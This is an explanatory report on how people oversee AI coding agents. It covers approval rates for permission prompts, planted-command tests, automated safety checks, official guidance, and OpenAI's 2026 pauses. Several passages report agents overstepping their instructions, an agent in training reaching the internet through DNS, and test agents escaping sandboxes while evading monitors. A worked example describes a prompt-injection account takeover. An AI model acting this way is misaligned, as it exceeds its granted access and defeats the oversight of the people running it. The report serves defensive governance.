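Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic mentions the figure in passing in its engineering article on auto mode, without giving a sample size or time period. In August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

Anthropic takes such rates as a sign that people approve without reading, but they could also mean that most requests are harmless. Let $q$ be the share of requests that a user should refuse, $h$ the share of those that the user does refuse, and $f$ the share of good requests that the user refuses by mistake. Then

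$$\text{approval rate}=1-qh-(1-q)f.$$

If 7% of requests deserve refusal and the user refuses exactly those, the approval rate is 93%. If the user instead refuses 7% of requests at random, the approval rate is still 93%, but 93% of the bad requests get through.

Researchers can distinguish careful users from inattentive ones only if they know which requests should be refused. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved. Only 143 testers refused. Overall, testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Inattention therefore probably explains much of the high approval rate.

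The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default for many users.

Auto mode's check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted-command study because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

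A careful person may still do better than the automated check. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

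People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. They may reject many plans over matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But a plan describes the whole job, which gives the user more to judge than a single command does.

### How oversight changes with experience

Users tend to check fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved every action automatically about 20% of the time, and those with at least 750 did so more than 40% of the time. The rate of user interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

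One interpretation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise in interruptions, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

The comparison may not show that experience changes anyone's behaviour, because people who distrust the agent may stop using it early, leaving a more trusting group at 750 sessions. The figures also don't show how many interruptions prevented harm.

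Users often widen access without a formal test. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. An organisation that relies on staff to approve each action should check whether they have turned the prompts off.

### Guidance and a disagreement between officials

Professional guidance mostly favours narrow permissions, with human approval for serious actions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, lists "excessive agency" as one of the main risks for applications built on language models. It attributes the problem to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and recommends human approval for high-impact actions. The US standards agency NIST already applies least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires, to "processes acting on behalf of users" in its catalogue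 of security controls. That description fits an agent.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, gives more specific rules in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He would give every agent its own identity. He would limit an agent working for one person to actions that both the agent and that person are allowed to take. He would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it, and have the agent ask before deleting shared data.

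US officials disagree about how often a person should be involved in an agent's work. At a discussion in Washington on 21 October, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be in the loop (MeriTalk, 2026). Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. He also said that an agent shouldn't inherit the access rights of the employee using it.

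Anthropic's study supports Rojas on routine steps, since a person who has already seen 50 requests adds little protection. That isn't a reason to keep people out of larger decisions, such as which permissions an agent gets. Phogat's rule would be easier to sustain if it applied only to those decisions and a few dangerous actions.

### How OpenAI withdrew access in 2026

OpenAI restricted its own agents several times this year, usually after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after limited use revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI responded by creating new tests based on the failures and adding monitoring that follows a whole session and can pause it.

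Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training and a new rule for responding to alerts. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and must pause the run if they can't, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

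Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run these models.

In September, OpenAI paused tool-enabled work on its most capable models after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, according to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October, after 11 days. However, OpenAI says that frontier training will continue without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

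OpenAI decided to resume partly because of tests that looked for the worst an agent could do. The test agents escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. These tests are more relevant evidence than a month without incidents would have been, because the agents were trying to get out.

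However, OpenAI both wanted the access and judged whether it was safe to restore. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in the company's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

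### Testing a request for write access

Suppose a company's support agent reads customers' emails and looks up their records. It drafts address changes, and staff enter them in the customer database. The support team asks for write access so that the agent can make the changes itself. (The company and the numbers are invented.)

The company should first measure the gain from write access by running the agent on past requests, using a copy of the database. If the agent drafts the right change 97% of the time with or without write access, the access doesn't improve its accuracy. It does save staff two minutes on each of 500 changes a week. That is about 17 hours, worth $500 at $30 an hour.

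But without the check, the company pays for the errors that staff would have caught. The agent makes 15 errors a week, and each costs $50 if nobody catches it. If staff catch 80% of them, removing their check costs $600 a week, which is more than it saves. If they catch only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's study, removing it costs about $100 a week. The company can test how closely its staff check by planting a few wrong changes among the drafts.

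These figures cover only ordinary mistakes. To find the worst reachable outcome, the company should ask what an attacker who controlled the agent could do. Thakker recommends assuming that a prompt injection will eventually succeed and then testing how far the hijacked agent can get. With write access to the whole database, an attacker could delete every record, or replace a customer's email address with their own and use a password reset to take over the account.

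The account takeover requires changing only one field once, so a daily cap on changes wouldn't prevent it. The company could prevent this attack by letting the agent write only to the postal-address field. It should then check which other agents read that field. If a shipping agent does, someone who can make the support agent change an address can also redirect a parcel.

On Anthropic's scale of harm, a fully reversible action scores 0 out of 10 and deleting rows from a live database scores 7. If the company keeps a customer's old address, it can undo a change to the record in seconds, but it can't easily recall a parcel that has already shipped. It could therefore notify the customer and wait a day before giving the shipping agent the new address. A nightly backup is less useful than keeping the old address, because restoring the backup would also erase legitimate changes made since.

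Finally, the grant should expire. The company might set it to end after 30 days, or sooner if the model changes or the agent gets a new tool. Thakker advises repeating the tests for known attacks whenever someone adds a tool or a connection. To renew the grant, the support team would have to show that the agent still saves time and that its error rate hasn't risen.

The person responsible for the database should make the decision. The support team gets the saved hours, while customers and other departments bear much of the risk. On these numbers, and if staff catch few errors, a reasonable decision would be:

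| Permission | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a change | Keep | A person still has to apply it |
| Change one postal address | Grant for 30 days, with a one-day delay | It saves time, and the company can reverse a mistake before anything ships |
| Change an email address, phone number or bank details | Require a person's approval each time | One wrong change could give away an account or a payment |
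| Delete records or change many at once | Refuse | The task doesn't require it |

If 20 of 500 weekly requests involve an email address, phone number or bank details, a person who has to approve only those 20 is more likely to read each one properly than someone who has to approve all 500.
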